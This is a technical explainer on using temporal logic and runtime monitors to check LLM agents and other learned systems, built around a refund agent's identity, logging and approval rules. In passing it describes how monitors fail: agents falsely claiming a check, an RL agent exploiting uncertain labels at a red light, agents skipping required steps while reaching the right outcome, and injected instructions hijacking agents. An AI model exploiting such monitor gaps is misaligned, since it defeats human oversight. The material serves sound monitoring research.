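# Temporal-logic specifications for monitoring the behaviour of learned systems

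## Traces, temporal operators and monitors

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for making statements about sequences. Its formulas can state that something always holds, that it eventually happens, or that it stays true until something else occurs. Computer scientists have used temporal logic since the late 1970s to state what programs and circuits should do. It can also state requirements for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include language-model agents and the perception networks of cars. A program called a monitor checks a record of the system's behaviour against the requirement and reports whether the system met it.

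A shop uses a customer-service agent built on a language model, with tools to check a customer's identity, issue a refund and log the refund. The agent must check identity before it issues a refund, and it must log every refund. At the end, it writes to the customer, "Your refund is on its way." The message is the same whether the agent checked identity before the refund, after it or not at all. The shop's records are of limited help, because they still look complete when the identity check came a minute too late.

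Agents often reach the right outcome without following the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. It graded each run on the final state of the business records and, separately, on the process the agent followed. In its opening example, two agents file the same bank dispute, but one leaves out a notice that US banking rules require in that case. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right outcome, but only 116 of those also followed the process, so 80% of the apparent successes had broken some requirement. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such runs "corrupt successes".

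The 80% needs some care because it depends largely on an LLM judge, a language model that decides from the trace whether the agent met a requirement. In 329 of the 466 bad runs, only this judge found a problem, and it agreed with a human expert on 88% of the 120 traces that the team used to refine it. Fixed rules, such as those on event order and tool permissions, caught the other 137 runs, which is still nearly a quarter of all the runs that outcome grading would have passed.

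Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, found a wider gap on synthetic workflows with simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. Qwen3-Next-80B showed the opposite pattern, passing 68.6% of the order checks but getting only 43.3% of the answers right. Calling tools in the wrong order may be harmless in an arithmetic exercise, but it defeats the purpose of an identity check.

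### Formulas on a five-step trace

Checking the order of events requires a trace, the recorded sequence of a system's inputs and outputs, with one entry per step. For a tool-using agent, an entry might contain the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. Formulas use atomic propositions instead of these raw entries. Atomic propositions are basic statements that are true or false at a step, and a labelling function determines which of them hold at each step. We assume for now that the labels are correct and that each proposition is true only at the step where the event happens.

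Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the standard temporal logic over single sequences. Its grammar fits on one line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A formula is thus an atomic proposition p, or it comes from smaller formulas by "not", "and", "next" (X) or "until" (U). The meaning of a formula depends on the step at which one evaluates it. For a finite trace, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define the temporal operators as follows:

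- X φ holds at step i if there is a step i+1 and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, with j no earlier than i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ, "eventually φ", abbreviates *true* U φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always φ", abbreviates ¬F ¬φ: φ holds now and at every later step.

The trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step, step 0. The formula φ → ψ, read "if φ then ψ", is shorthand for "not (φ and not ψ)", so it is true at every step where φ is false.

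The shop's two rules become ¬refund U verified (no refund until the agent has verified the customer's identity) and G(refund → F logged) (after every refund, eventually a log entry). Here is a run in which the agent does its job, with the parts of the second formula worked out at each step:

| Step | What happens | True proposition | F logged | refund → F logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customer asks for a refund | request | true | true |
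| 1 | Identity check succeeds | verified | true | true |
| 2 | Agent issues the refund | refund | true | true |
| 3 | Agent writes the log entry | logged | true | true |
| 4 | Agent sends the closing message | reply | false | true |

The table is easiest to fill in from the bottom up. Step 4 has no log entry and no later steps, so F logged is false there. Step 3 has a log entry, so F logged is true there and at every earlier step. The implication in the last column could fail only at step 2, the only step with a refund, but F logged is true at that step. The implication is therefore true at every step, so G(refund → F logged) holds at step 0.

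The first rule holds. Step 1 is the only step where *verified* is true, so the formula requires that no refund occurred at any earlier step. The only earlier step is step 0, and it has no refund.

Suppose a second agent takes the same actions in a worse order: request, refund, identity check, log entry, closing message. The log rule still holds because the refund at step 1 is logged at step 3. The identity rule fails because the refund comes before *verified* first holds, at step 2.

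"Until" requires its right-hand side to happen eventually, so a conversation in which the customer only asks about opening hours violates ¬refund U verified, although nobody did anything wrong. The usual fix is a weaker "until" that also accepts a trace with no refund at all. Definitions also differ on whether the left-hand side must still hold at the step where the right-hand side becomes true. The definition above does not require this, but the introductory one in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) does. If an agent sends the identity check and the refund in one batch, and the trace records the batch as one step, the trace satisfies the formula only under the first definition. This could matter in practice, as Elkoussy and Perez report that models batch calls that should be made one after another.

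### Infinite and finite traces

LTL started out with infinite traces. When Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic as a tool for reasoning about programs, most work on correctness concerned programs that start, compute something and stop. For those it is enough to relate the input to the final output. An operating system, however, is not normally meant to halt, and its users want an answer to every request, which can be written as G(request → F granted). Such behaviour has no natural end, so it calls for an infinite sequence. Pnueli needed only G ("always") and F ("eventually") for this, and the paper's system does not include "next" or "until". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, bring programs that do stop into the same framework by repeating the final state forever.

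Padding a finite trace by repeating its last entry suits states better than events. If the last entry in an agent's trace is a refund, the padded trace shows the agent issuing refunds forever. For conversations and tool calls, evaluating the formula on the finite trace itself is more natural, but it changes the meaning of some formulas.

At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step. The formulas X ¬refund and ¬X refund are therefore equivalent on an infinite sequence, but at the end of a finite trace the first is false and the second is true. For this reason, *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes a strong "next", which is false at the end of a finite trace, from a weak "next", which is true there.

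Finite traces also change the meaning of G F φ, which is easier to miss. On an infinite sequence the formula means that φ holds infinitely often, but on a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both it and F G φ mean only that φ holds at the last step. If someone copies G F reply from an operating systems textbook to require that the agent keep the customer informed, any trace that ends with a reply will satisfy the rule. The log rule keeps its meaning on finite traces because an implication separates its "always" from its "eventually".

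### Deadlines, safety and liveness

Even so, the log rule is weak, because a log entry a thousand steps after the refund would satisfy it. Pnueli deliberately set aside whether a system responds within milliseconds or within ten seconds, and later logics added time bounds to the operators. F[a,b] φ holds at step i if φ holds at some step from i+a to i+b. When time moves in whole steps, this is only an abbreviation. For example, F[2,3] φ is the same as (X X φ) or (X X X φ). The rule G(refund → F[0,1] logged) requires the log entry no later than one step after the refund. The first agent satisfies this rule, but the second does not, because its log entry comes two steps after the refund.

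Steps can vary in duration. One tool call may take a few milliseconds and the next a minute, so a real-time deadline needs timestamps in the trace. For quantities that vary continuously, such as a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, signal temporal logic (STL) allows real-valued time bounds and adds numerical thresholds to the formulas.

A deadline also changes what kind of requirement the rule is. A safety requirement demands that nothing bad happens, a liveness requirement that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider gave the distinction its usual formal shape, in terms of what can still happen after the part of a run seen so far:

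- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

G(refund → F logged) is a liveness property, since a missing log entry may still arrive later. Adding the bound [0,1] to F makes it a safety property, because a refund that isn't logged within one step is a permanent violation. The identity rule has a safety part, which forbids a refund before verification, and a liveness part, which requires verification to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

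The distinction matters most while the agent is still running. The framework of Elkoussy and Perez can add each proposed tool call to the trace so far and block the call if it definitely violates an enforceable rule. That would stop the second agent's premature refund. It cannot enforce "eventually log the refund" this way, because no single call breaks that rule, so the check has to wait until the run ends. Until then, a monitor must be able to return "undecided" as well as "true" or "false".

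### Monitoring, proof and testing

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A monitor can work online, as the system runs, or offline, from recordings. In both cases, the verdict applies only to the execution being monitored.

A proof covers all executions. In model checking, the best-known automatic method, an engineer supplies a model of the system, and a program examines every computation the model allows. This is also a harder mathematical problem than monitoring. A monitor determines whether one sequence belongs to the set of acceptable sequences, whereas a model checker determines whether one set of sequences is contained in another. If nondeterministic finite automata describe the sets, the first problem is NLOGSPACE-complete and the second is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE is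 provably the larger class.

Ordinary testing also looks at single executions, but it compares the output with an answer written in advance. For the refund agent, that would mean listing customers' messages with the correct reply to each, and there are a great many correct replies. A monitor needs no expected answer. It accepts any wording and any sequence of actions that satisfies the formulas, including in conversations that nobody foresaw. It does not search for inputs that make an agent misbehave, so testers still have to find them. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* acknowledges that working from single traces limits coverage. The absence of violations in past conversations does not prove that the next one will satisfy the formulas.

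Monitoring is usually the only practical option for large learned systems. A proof about the refund agent would need a model of everything that shapes its behaviour, including the language model, the tools, the shop's database and a customer who can type anything. Model checking works mainly for systems with finitely many states, and even then the number of states often becomes unmanageably large. Bartocci and colleagues call complete formal verification "impossible, if not meaningless" for systems that interact with the physical world, for which no exact model exists in practice. Much the same seems true of an agent that deals with the public. Even a developer who has all the network's weights may have no model of the whole system that a checker could search. Monitoring works on a black box, provided that the trace records what the formulas refer to.

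Ordinary software around the learned part can still enforce some guarantees. In the default mode of *CXBench*, Yu and colleagues give the agent no tool for submitting anything, so it can only prepare a draft. A conventional program submits the draft after the customer has confirmed matching details. If that program is correct, confirmation precedes submission in every run, whatever the language model does. The shop could likewise build a refund tool that pays only after an identity check has succeeded. Duties that concern the agent's own wording, such as giving a required notice or making no misleading promises, are harder to build in, and Yu and colleagues check them afterwards on the trace.

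The trace records the system's outputs, and a labelling function turns each entry into atomic propositions. The monitor evaluates every formula of the specification on the labelled trace and returns a verdict for each. These verdicts form the satisfaction vector, an example of what Bartocci and colleagues call reducing complex behaviour to a short vector of bits and numbers. With STL, an entry in the vector can be a robustness value, which also gives the margin by which the formula is satisfied or violated. For the identity rule, the log rule and the log rule with its deadline, the first agent's vector is (1, 1, 1) and the second agent's is (0, 1, 0). Elkoussy and Perez reduce the vector to a single score by giving each rule a weight and subtracting the violated share of the total weight from 1. With equal weights, the agents score 1 and 1/3. With weights of 8, 1 and 1, the second agent's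 score drops to 1/10, although its behaviour is the same.

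## Labelling functions and their errors

The monitor in the refund example reads only the propositions labelled true at each step, not the conversation itself. So far we have assumed that these labels are correct. This is reasonable when a proposition is about a refund tool that returns a receipt, but much less so when it is about tone or what a camera has detected.

The sets come from a labelling function, which Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define as a map:

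L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

Here (I × O)⁺ is the set of all non-empty sequences of input–output pairs, P is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. After each step, the function takes the sequence of input–output pairs so far and returns the propositions that hold now.

Research on reinforcement learning often uses a narrower definition. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) let the labels depend on a single transition, consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. That works if the state of a simulated world contains everything relevant, but a single message in a conversation rarely does. If the customer writes "yes", the proposition *confirmed* is true only if the agent has just asked for confirmation, and finding out what the customer agreed to may require reading several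 earlier messages.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how well an LLM judge detects faults without the history of a run. The testbed is a simulated support desk with 400 exactly labelled runs. A program made some of these by inserting one fault into a correct run. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that received only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean runs just as often because its input was identical for both. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 clean runs. The failure without the history would carry over to real conversations, because no model can detect a difference that is absent from its input. The perfect score may not, because the simulated desk is small and scripted.

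Rereading a long history at every step takes a lot of computation. *PrefixGuard* (2026) avoids this by evaluating propositions on the current event and the state of an automaton that summarises the earlier events. A proposition can then mean "the run has entered the verification phase". The accuracy of the summary depends on the automaton, which is built from recorded runs.

A labelling function with access to the history can also track conditions over time that the formula would otherwise express. If *verified* stays true from the identity check onwards, the identity rule becomes G(refund → verified), and the labelling function has to record that the check happened. One could even ask a language model whether "every refund followed an identity check" and use no formula. Alamdari and colleagues instead use the language model to label single events and the monitor to check their order, because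 LLM judges did worse at patterns over time.

### Ways to label a step

Some propositions are harder to label than others. A shop can easily label "A payment was made", but it is hard to label "The customer was warmly greeted", which comes from a customer-service rule that Alamdari and colleagues use as an example.

| Labelling function | "A payment was made" | "The customer was warmly greeted" |
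|---|---|---|
| Structured tool call | Reliable if it checks the returned status | No tool call to read |
| Keyword matching | Also matches "your payment was not made" | Finds "welcome" but misses the tone |
| Numerical threshold | Works on the amount debited | Needs a warmth score from another model |
| Trained classifier | Unnecessary if payment records exist | Workable with enough labelled greetings |
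| Language model | May accept an agent's false claim of payment | Usually the most practical choice |

Elkoussy and Perez's propositions can match a tool's name, its arguments and the value it returns. The returned value matters because a payment call that timed out is only an attempt. A proposition about payments is easy to evaluate mainly because the payment system already defines what counts as a payment, and no comparable definition exists for warmth.

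Keyword checks are easy to run, but they often test something slightly different from the intended proposition. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked models questions about code repositories and checked whether each answer was grounded, meaning that every file path, identifier and number in it had appeared in some tool output. They extracted these items by pattern matching and compared the results with an LLM judge's. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of traces. The pattern check labelled 20.9% of the answers grounded and the judge only 6.4%, but two labellers with those rates would agree about 75% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.09.

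Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the pattern check as a necessary but not sufficient condition, but their figures don't fit this. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the pattern check, the two would have agreed on 85.5% of traces. The judge must have accepted some answers that the pattern check rejected, about 4% of the total. The pattern check also accepts any refusal, because an answer that names no files has nothing to verify. The two labellers were probably measuring different propositions under the same name.

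Thresholds work well for amounts, distances and speeds, but they lose information when they turn a model's probability into a yes or no. Li and colleagues describe a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to gold in a cell that contains only pyrite, and a threshold of 0.5 reduces this to the label "gold".

A trained classifier can learn propositions that no one can write down as a rule, but it cannot recover information that the sensors did not capture. In a driving game, Li and colleagues trained neural networks to label whether the car had run a red light. The car has only a forward-facing camera, so the image does not show the colour of the light when the car reverses through the junction. The labels stayed uncertain even with continued training on new data. GPT-4o, with no training on the game, did the labelling almost as well as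 the purpose-built classifier.

Language models can label almost any proposition that people can describe, but the description needs interpretation. *RvLLM* (Zhang, Emma and colleagues, 2025) first works out what a rule means in the given context, then reasons about whether an output is consistent with it. One of its tests uses Singapore's Rapid Transit Systems Act, and statutes tend to need this kind of interpretation. For the refund agent, it is sensible to label payments, refunds and identity checks from tool calls, and to use a language model only for propositions such as the greeting.

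### How label errors grow with length

Let *good* stand for a condition that should hold at every step, such as "the message contains no insult". The rule is G *good*, and an agent follows it for 100 steps. At each step, the labelling function has a 1% chance of wrongly labelling the step as bad, independently of the other steps. The trace passes only if all 100 labels are right, which has probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the monitor has about a 63% chance of raising a false alarm.

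If labelling errors are independent and a single wrong label triggers a false alarm, the probability of a false alarm over n steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the error rate per step. With ε = 1%, this probability is about 10% for 10 steps and over 99.99% for 1,000 steps. Keeping it to 5% on a 100-step trace requires an error rate of about 0.05%, or one wrong label in roughly 2,000 steps.

Suppose one conversation in 20 contains a real insult, and the labelling function detects it 99% of the time. If alarms also go off in 63% of the other conversations, about 92% of all alarms are false, which makes them too unreliable to be useful. Even in a conversation with a real insult, the first alarm may point to the wrong step.

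Conversely, a single false label can satisfy an "eventually" formula. Suppose the agent never writes a log entry, but at each step the labelling function has an independent 1% chance of reporting one. Over 100 steps, the trace has a 63% chance of wrongly satisfying F logged. This is arguably worse than a false alarm, which at least leads someone to look at the trace.

Deadlines reduce the chance that a false label hides a violation. If an agent issues a refund at step 2 of a 100-step trace and never logs it, a false *logged* label at any of the 98 steps from then on satisfies G(refund → F logged). The chance of this is again about 63%. Under G(refund → F[0,1] logged), only a false label at step 2 or 3 can hide the omission, and the chance drops to about 2%.

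All these figures are for independent errors. If the labelling function instead misreads either every step of a trace or none, still at an average rate of 1%, the false-alarm probability for G good falls from 63% to 1%. If every trace contains exactly one wrong label, it rises to 100%. With an average error rate of 1%, the false-alarm probability can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how errors at different steps are related.

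A language model's labelling errors probably cluster. A model that mislabels a harmless regional expression as an insult is likely to do so whenever the expression appears. False alarms then occur in fewer conversations than if errors were independent, but they recur for the same customers. Asking the model for the same label several times does not help much. A majority vote over three labels would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.03% if the errors were independent, but the rate stays at 1% if all three labels come from the same mistake.

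A second, more useful source of evidence is disagreement between parts of the system. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) compare the outputs of different parts of a self-driving car, such as the obstacles found by the lidar and by the camera. If the two conflict, at least one is wrong, so an error can be detected without knowing the true scene. Their algorithms then look for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results of all the comparisons. A probabilistic version allows for unreliable comparisons.

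The system under observation can also influence the labelling errors. Li and colleagues trained agents with yes-or-no labels, and one agent often reversed through the red light, where the labels were uncertain, because this got it through the junction faster. An error rate measured on ordinary driving would be a poor estimate of the error rate on that agent's traces.

### Measured accuracy

Alamdari and colleagues tested six language models as labelling functions in three text-based environments. Accuracy was 98–99% in a simulated science laboratory, 87–99% in a cooking game, where only the smallest model fell below 98%, and 77–79% in a logistics puzzle about loading trucks. Alamdari and colleagues call language models "highly effective" labellers, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy in the logistics puzzle.

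The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But capability may not be the main obstacle in the puzzle, since a model with 7 billion parameters scored 77% and the much larger GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78%. The models were prompted to judge whether a particular action satisfies a proposition, but whether a loading area is free depends on everything the agent has loaded and unloaded before. If the models lacked this history, a larger model would not help.

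High accuracy can also be misleading when an event is rare. If the event occurs at one step in 50, a function that always returns "false" is right 98% of the time but misses every violation of a rule that forbids the event. Evaluating a function for monitoring therefore requires both the share of events it detects and the share of other steps it wrongly labels as events.

The reference labels also contain errors. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether phone-operating agents had succeeded in 931 runs, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Successes and failures were almost equally common, so chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa is roughly 0.77. This is far higher than the kappa of 0.09 between the pattern check and the judge,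 although the raw agreement rates differ by only 11 points. The students still disagreed more than 10% of the time about whether a run had succeeded, and people are unlikely to agree more often about warmth.

*Skill Coverage* (2026) sets out a sensible way to validate a labelling function. The team fixes the sample size in advance, draws a sample of requirements and traces, and checks whether human annotators agree. Then it runs the language model on the same sample. The team freezes the prompt, evidence format and label mapping only if the model's labels also agree with the human labels, and then applies them to all the traces.

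Even a careful validation may not transfer to another agent. As *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads. With known error rates, the usual correction for a share of flagged traces is

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

where r is the share of bad traces that the judge flags and f the share of good ones that it flags. If it flags 10% of traces, with r = 84% and f = 4%, the corrected share is 7.5%. If all one knows about a new agent is that f lies between 2% and 8%, the answer could be anywhere from 2.6% to 9.8%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends reporting such a range unless the calibration data cover the new agent. The correction also needs an informative judge. For Mohammadi's judge without the history, r equals f on the four silent fault types, and the formula divides by zero.

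### From uncertain labels to uncertain verdicts

A monitor can keep a probability for each label instead of forcing it to be true or false. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an event is from a sensor's report. That probability can differ a lot from the sensor's accuracy. If an event occurs at one step in 100 and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not the event occurs, a positive report means only a 50% chance that the event happened.

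The monitor must then carry these probabilities through the formula. Parac and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, work with reward machines, which are finite-state machines that read propositions and issue rewards. A monitor for a temporal formula can have the same structure. For the identity rule it needs three states: waiting, satisfied and violated. Suppose the agent checks identity by asking questions in the chat, and the labelling function gives a 90% probability that the answers amount to *verified*. The monitor is then in "satisfied" with probability 0.9 and in "waiting" with probability 0.1. If a refund follows and its label is certain, the 0.1 moves to "violated", and the monitor reports a 10% chance of a violation. With yes-or-no labels, the monitor would report "satisfied", and if that was wrong, the error would carry over to every later step.

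Li and colleagues call this method independent belief updating. At each step it multiplies the probability of each old state by the probability of each possible set of labels, and adds up the products that lead to the same new state. This wrongly treats the labels at each step as independent of those at earlier steps. If the mining robot repeatedly digs in a cell to which it assigns a 30% chance of containing gold, the method gives a probability of 0.3 that the robot has gold after one dig, 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7^k after k. The probability should stay at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or does not. The agents trained with this method kept digging in the same place. In a cleaning game, they often stayed in the hallway while their estimated probability that the kitchen was already clean kept rising.

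Li and colleagues instead favour training a model to predict the machine's state directly from the history, so that it can learn which labels belong together. This was the most accurate of their methods in every environment, and agents that used it performed about as well as agents with perfect labels. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) had likewise found that belief updating was much more robust when it accounted for how propositions depend on each other over time. However, such a model is specific to one machine and needs training data with the true states, which may be scarce for rare events. Another drawback for a monitor is that a learned model now decides the temporal part, which the formula was supposed to make exact.

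A set of candidate traces can represent labelling uncertainty without probabilities. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider every trace that differs from the observed one in at most k labels. With two propositions a and b, the observed trace {a}{b} and k = 1, the candidates are the trace itself and the four versions with one label changed. The paper uses these sets to learn formulas from examples, but a monitor could also use them, reporting "satisfied" if all candidates satisfy the formula, "violated" if none do, and "uncertain" otherwise.

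For the first refund agent, this would be very cautious. Its trace has 25 labels (five steps times five propositions). Either of two single changes would break the identity rule: removing *verified* at step 1 or adding *refund* at step 0. The verdict for k = 1 is therefore "uncertain". It becomes "satisfied" if the monitor treats labels from tool calls as certain and allows changes only to the others. The sets also grow fast, and a trace with 100 steps and five propositions has 125,251 candidates for k = 2.

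Sometimes the error is in the recording rather than the labels. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) models channels that corrupt, lose or repeat entries, or swap neighbouring ones. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory, for example, sometimes arrive out of order. The framework can be used to state which formulas are immune to which disturbances. Repeated entries do not affect the identity rule, but swapping steps 1 and 2 of the first agent's trace produces the second agent's trace and changes the verdict from satisfied to violated. The log rule is unaffected by that swap, but with its one-step deadline it fails if the recorder duplicates the refund entry.

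### Soundness relative to the labels

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound. If it returns "violated", no continuation of the history can satisfy the formula, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The theorem assumes a "perfect labeling function", meaning one that never assigns an incorrect proposition or leaves out a relevant one.

The proof thus covers the step from labels to verdict, but not the step from conversation to labels. Suppose the agent writes "I have verified your identity" without having done so, and the labelling function marks *verified*. The monitor then reports that the identity rule holds, which is true of the labelled trace but not of the conversation. A better monitor would not catch the error, because an agent that had verified the user's identity would produce the same labelled trace.

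Alamdari and colleagues make some allowance for noise. In the basic version of their algorithm, a violation is final, so one wrong label at step 3 would mark the rest of the trace as violating. A second version restarts the formula after each verdict, so it can count violations. Under the formula G good, with a 1% error rate, a faultless agent triggers one false alarm per 100 steps on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. An operator who knows this rate can look for agents that exceed it.

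The theorem still gives a guarantee when labels are imperfect, but a weaker one. If p is the probability that every label a verdict depends on is correct, the verdict is correct with probability at least p. For "always good" on the faultless 100-step trace, if each label independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, p is only about 37%.

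## Formulas for behavioural requirements

Even with perfect labels, a monitor gives wrong verdicts if the formula does not mean what its author intended. Such mistakes are hard to notice, because a wrong formula is usually well-formed and often agrees with the right one on ordinary traces. The shop has four requirements for its refund agent:

1. The agent checks identity before any refund.
2. The agent answers every request within three steps.
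3. A refund above $500 needs approval for that same refund.
4. The refund amount that the agent states to the customer matches the ledger.

### Order and deadlines

The formula G(verified → F refund) reverses the implication in the identity requirement, though it follows the order in which the requirement mentions the check and the refund. It requires a refund after every identity check, so an agent violates it by checking a customer's identity and then rightly refusing the refund. An agent that never checks anyone satisfies it, even if it gives a refund, as in the trace request, refund, log entry, closing message. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested how well language models turn requirements into LTL and found that they often made the same mistake in one of the requirements.

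The formula should start from the refund and look back. Past-time operators make this possible:

- O φ, "once φ", holds at step i if φ holds at step i or at some earlier step.
- Y φ, "previously φ", holds at step i if there is a step i−1 and φ holds there.
- φ S ψ, "φ since ψ", holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j no later than i, and φ holds at every step after j up to and including i.

The requirement becomes G(refund → O verified). This is equivalent to correcting ¬refund U verified by replacing U with the weaker "until", so it also accepts a conversation without any refund. If the agent sends the check and the refund in one batch, the check still satisfies O verified. A shop that wants the check at an earlier step can write G(refund → Y O verified).

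The value of O verified depends only on the current step and earlier ones, so a monitor can decide whether to allow a refund as soon as the agent proposes it. Past-time formulas therefore suit rules about what an agent may do next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that checks past-time safety policies on conversations with language models.

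The deadline requirement, G(request → F[0,3] reply), refers to future steps. The easiest mistake is to leave out G ("always") and write request → F[0,3] reply, which reads almost like the English sentence but applies only to step 0. Suppose the customer makes a request at step 0 and gets a reply at step 1, then makes another request at step 2 and gets no reply until step 6. The correct formula fails because the second reply should have come by step 5. The shorter formula is satisfied because it covers only the first request. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that a missing "always" was the most common error when people wrote LTL. Another mistake is to write G(request → X X X reply), which requires a reply exactly three steps later and rejects a faster one.

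The well-behaved agent from the five-step trace violates the correct formula because its only message comes at step 4. It could comply by sending "I'm looking into it" at step 1, provided the labelling function labels that message as an answer.

### Recurring patterns

The identity rule is an example of precedence, in which one event must come before another. The deadline rule is an example of response, in which one event must follow another. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92% fitted a small set of such patterns. The main ones look like this for the refund agent:

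| Pattern | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The agent never reveals a card number | G ¬card_number |
| Existence | The agent sends at least one message | F reply |
| Bounded existence | The agent issues at most one refund | G(refund → ¬X F refund) |
| Precedence | An identity check comes before any refund | G(refund → O verified) |
| Response | A log entry follows every refund | G(refund → F logged) |

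The 92% may not hold for conversations. The specifications came from fields such as hardware, communication protocols and avionics. Some were coursework by students of one of the researchers, who also did the matching by hand. Still, three of the shop's four requirements are precedence rules of some kind, and the fourth is a response rule.

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the trace in which it applies. The scope can be the whole trace, the part before or after some event, or the part between two events. "No refund after the customer cancels" is absence with an "after" scope: G(cancelled → G ¬refund). Without the inner G, the formula forbids a refund only at the step of the cancellation and allows one a step later. Greenman and colleagues list this as a typical error as well.

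Counting events is more awkward. On infinite traces, "at most one refund" can be written as G(refund → X G ¬refund). On a finite trace, an agent whose only refund comes at the last step violates this formula, because X is always false there. The version in the table avoids this by putting the negation before the X. Higher counts need longer formulas. In an example from Dwyer and colleagues, a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. The LTL formula needs five nested "untils".

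A simpler solution is to count outside the formula. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) keeps a counter for each tool and lets formulas use comparisons such as "the number of refund calls is at most 3" as atomic propositions. Rates are similarly difficult to express. As *SoK* points out, past-time LTL cannot do arithmetic, so a limit on the rate of false alarms in a rolling window requires a logic or language that can.

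### Approvals and amounts

Dwyer and colleagues warn that the precedence and response patterns do not pair events one to one. If a customer makes requests at steps 0 and 1, a single reply at step 2 satisfies the deadline rule for both. This may be acceptable for replies, but it is a serious gap for approvals.

Suppose the shop writes its third requirement as G(large_refund → O approved). A customer asks for refunds on two orders, $600 for order 17 and $900 for order 18. A manager approves the refund for order 17, and the agent then pays the refund for order 18. The trace contains an approval before the large refund, so it satisfies the formula.

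The propositions *approved* and *large_refund* carry no information about which refund they concern. First-order temporal logic adds this information by giving propositions arguments and allowing quantifiers over their values. Let refund(r, a) mean that the agent issues refund r for an amount of a dollars, and approved(r) that a manager approves refund r. The requirement is then

G ∀r ∀a ((refund(r, a) ∧ a > 500) → O approved(r))

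In the example, the agent issues refund 18 for $900, so the formula requires approved(18) to be true at that step or earlier. Only approved(17) was true, so the trace violates the formula.

The agent could still get approval for $600 and then pay $6,000 on the same refund. The shop can prevent this by including the amount in the approval, as approved(r, a). The agent could also pay the same refund twice, because "once" does not use up an approval, so the shop also needs a rule allowing at most one payment per refund.

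Monitors need more memory to evaluate formulas with quantifiers. To evaluate O verified, a monitor only has to store one bit, but for O approved(r) it has to store a list of all refunds approved so far. Xiao and colleagues avoid quantifiers by storing a value from one event, such as an account number, and testing whether a later call contains the same value. One stored value is enough as long as only one refund is open at a time.

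The trace must also record the approvals. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can hijack an agent. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs. On banking tasks, where the agent's job is to make payments, they flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs.

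The problem was in AgentDojo's traces, not the formulas. The traces contain no approvals, so O approved is always false and "no risky action without approval" reduces to "no risky action". Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

Another collection that they used, STAC, does contain some approvals. In one run, an agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes something, which the rule allows. These general rules do not check the arguments of tool calls, and they link an approval only to the run as a whole. Confirmation for one record would therefore also cover the deletion of another, which is the mistake in G(large_refund → O approved). Kekatos and colleagues use more specific rules that do check arguments, for example to determine whether a payee appeared earlier in the trace.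 Their logic, metric first-order temporal logic, can also limit how old an approval may be, for example to 24 hours.

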